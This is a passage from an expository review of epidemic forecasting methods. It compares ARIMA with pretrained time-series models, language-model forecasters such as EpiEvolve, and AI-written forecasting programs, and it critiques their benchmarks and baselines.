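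Repeating that last value, as an ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant does, would have given an error of about 0.2%, lower than that of any model in the study. The hybrid improved on ARIMA because the extra input stopped the forecast from climbing, but changing ARIMA's constant would have done this better. A test on the growth phase of the outbreak would have been far more useful. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their models might not forecast sudden peaks well.

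### Pretrained models

A neural network that replaces ARIMA in a new outbreak needs training data that don't exist yet. The network that forecast influenza-like illness in 2021 and 2022, for example, became erratic when its training record began in 2020. Pretrained time-series models are meant to solve this problem. Developers train them on huge collections of series from many fields, and forecasters can then apply them to a short record with little or no further training.

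*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on diseases. It uses 40 public datasets, 21 on COVID-19, 9 on dengue, and the rest on influenza, measles, chickenpox, tuberculosis, Zika and chikungunya. Each dataset has 4 to 107 related series, usually one per region. The study compared 15 models at three horizons, which were 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data.

Two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. Chronos-2 ranked best at the two shorter horizons and TimesFM at the longest, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Both models were less reliable on short records with many zeros, where simpler machine-learning methods sometimes did better, especially over short horizons. Many outbreaks produce such records. For example, 75% of the observations in the Zika data from Mexico are zero. The simpler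 methods also tended to do better on mosquito-borne diseases, which have more irregular outbreaks.

*EpiCastBench* contains no ARIMA model, so it doesn't test whether pretrained models beat ARIMA. Panja and colleagues also left out vector autoregression, which forecasts several series together, because long runs of zeros make its estimates unstable. The only classical statistical model was the naive forecast, which had the highest typical error at every horizon.

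Repeating the last value is a weak baseline here because most of the COVID-19 datasets are daily and reported cases follow a weekly cycle, so a Sunday's count is a poor forecast for the next month. The flat baselines in the forecast hubs used weekly figures and were much harder to beat. The other models ran on default settings and were given only 24 observations at a time, while the pretrained models needed no tuning. The pretrained models might also have been trained on some of the test data, since all 40 datasets are public.

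Jafari and colleagues included ARIMA among the 26 models and variants they used to forecast influenza-like illness in the ten US health regions. Their weekly data covered about twenty years and ended in early 2025. The table shows the mean squared errors of five of these models and variants.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 |
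| Chronos-T5-base, pretrained on many fields | 0.151 | 0.483 | 0.850 | 1.247 |
| PatchTST, trained on influenza-like illness only | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on influenza admissions | 0.124 | 0.331 | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| MultiFoundationCore, a combination of pretrained models | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.627 |

ARIMA tied for tenth place at one week, beating every version of Chronos, but came last at four weeks. Its typical error (the square root of its score) was 11% larger than the best model's at one week and 78% larger at four. On the prediction $r^2$ scale from the measles studies, the four-week scores correspond to about 0.17 for ARIMA and 0.74 for the best model, so ARIMA was only a little better than a constant forecast.

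This is some of the strongest evidence against ARIMA at longer horizons, but Kandula and Shaman's ARIMA model came first on a similar task. They refitted their model weekly and gave it search data, whereas Jafari and colleagues trained each model once before testing it. Squared error also gives far more weight to the worst misses than the influenza challenge's log score, which had a floor.

Pretraining explains little of the accuracy gap between ARIMA and PatchTST, a neural network. Without pretraining, PatchTST had an error of 0.722 on four-week forecasts, and the best pretraining data lowered that by only about 6%. Retraining PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200 reduced its average error by 4%.

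How a model produces longer forecasts seems to matter more. ARIMA builds each week's forecast on the one before, so errors accumulate, whereas most of the best models forecast all four weeks at once. Jafari and colleagues tried both approaches with the same type of neural network. Forecasting all four weeks together reduced the four-week error from 0.829 to 0.735 but raised the one-week error from 0.121 to 0.145. A linear model can also have separate weights for each horizon, as the LASSO model for measles did, so part of ARIMA's disadvantage could be fixed without using a nonlinear model.

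Large models did not have this advantage when the record was short. Jafari and colleagues also forecast influenza hospital admissions, using about three years of data. Among the models that used only admissions, a deliberately tiny neural network was the most accurate. Its mean squared error was 27% lower than that of PatchTST, which had done very well with twenty years of data. The researchers did not test ARIMA on admissions.

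### Telling a model when a policy will change

Forecasters often know that a policy change is coming, and they could represent it in an ARIMAX model with an indicator, like the one for school closures in the town. But until the policy starts, the indicator is 0 throughout the record, so they can't estimate its coefficient from the data and have to get the size of the effect from another source.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, used earlier policy changes as examples for a pretrained forecasting model. They collected stretches of Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021, each with 30 observations around a known change in government policy. To forecast one stretch, they gave the model the others, including ones for different diseases. In one version they also gave it each observation's distance from the date of the change, and in another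 they withheld the date.

Knowing the date reduced the error by about 25% for three-step-ahead forecasts that were made shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded once the new data reflected the change.

The 25% leaves out part of what the model gained from outside information, because every version, even the one without the date, already included the direction of the policy's effect on cases. In a real outbreak, someone would have to judge that direction in advance and could get it wrong, for instance by expecting people to follow a rule that they ignore.

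Dudley and colleagues didn't compare their model with ARIMA. A fair baseline would be an ARIMA forecast that shifts on the announced date by the average effect of earlier policies, much as Hendry and Mizon suggest. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the pretrained model and how much from knowing the date.

### Forecasters built on language models

Language models can use information that never appears in a case series, such as a report that a new variant is spreading. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used one to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states from June 2021 to December 2022. Each week the model received recent trends, policy texts, vaccination figures and variant reports, and predicted one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

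Lu and colleagues trained the model on data up to May 2021, then kept its weights fixed. To let it adapt, they stored its past forecasts and their outcomes. After each week's results, the model wrote a one-sentence explanation of what went right or wrong, and the system turned recurring errors into rules. When a new variant appeared or errors jumped, the system gave less weight to stored forecasts and outcomes from before the change.

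| Method | Correct categories | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without updates | 56.1% | 5 |
| Language model with periodic retraining | 56.6% | 5 |
| Language model with stored past cases only | 59.1% | 4 |
| *EpiEvolve* | 62.9% | 2 |

The gain was largest when the Omicron subvariants BA.5 and BQ.1 were dominant. Accuracy under BA.5 rose from 43.1% to 56.3%. Periodic retraining, the closest equivalent to refitting an ARIMA model, hardly helped.

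Lu and colleagues also report that the COVID-19 hub's ensemble was right only 32.5% of the time, but this is a poor comparison because the ensemble forecasts numbers of admissions, which Lu's team converted into the five categories. Under BA.5, the converted forecasts were right 13.9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. This suggests a mismatch in the conversion more than a failure of the forecasts. The study includes neither an ARIMA model nor a simple rule such as repeating last week's category.

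The language model's forecasts may also have benefited from hindsight. The model came out in 2025, so its training text probably included accounts of the 2021 and 2022 waves. Giving it only the inputs available each week doesn't remove that information. This affects the comparison with the hub more than the comparison between versions of the language model, which all share that background information. A prospective test would avoid the problem.

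A language model can also write the forecasting program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that generates many candidate programs, scores them and builds on the better ones, sometimes by combining two methods. The researchers tested the programs on weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US jurisdictions during the 2024–25 season. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the COVID-19 hub's official ensemble, and ten of those came from combining existing methods.

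The ensemble is a strong benchmark, but the comparison of strategies used only three forecast dates. With four horizons and 52 places, that makes 624 forecasts per strategy, but they covered only six different weeks if the dates were consecutive. When a system produces many programs, some can easily come out ahead by luck over such a short period.

Real-time forecasters also had to work with the first, incomplete counts, so a retrospective program that used corrected counts would have had a considerable advantage. COVID-19 was also easy to forecast that season. The pooled autoregression in Delphi's review came within about 7% of the ensemble's score, so even a simple linear rule was close to the standard the AI-written programs had to beat.
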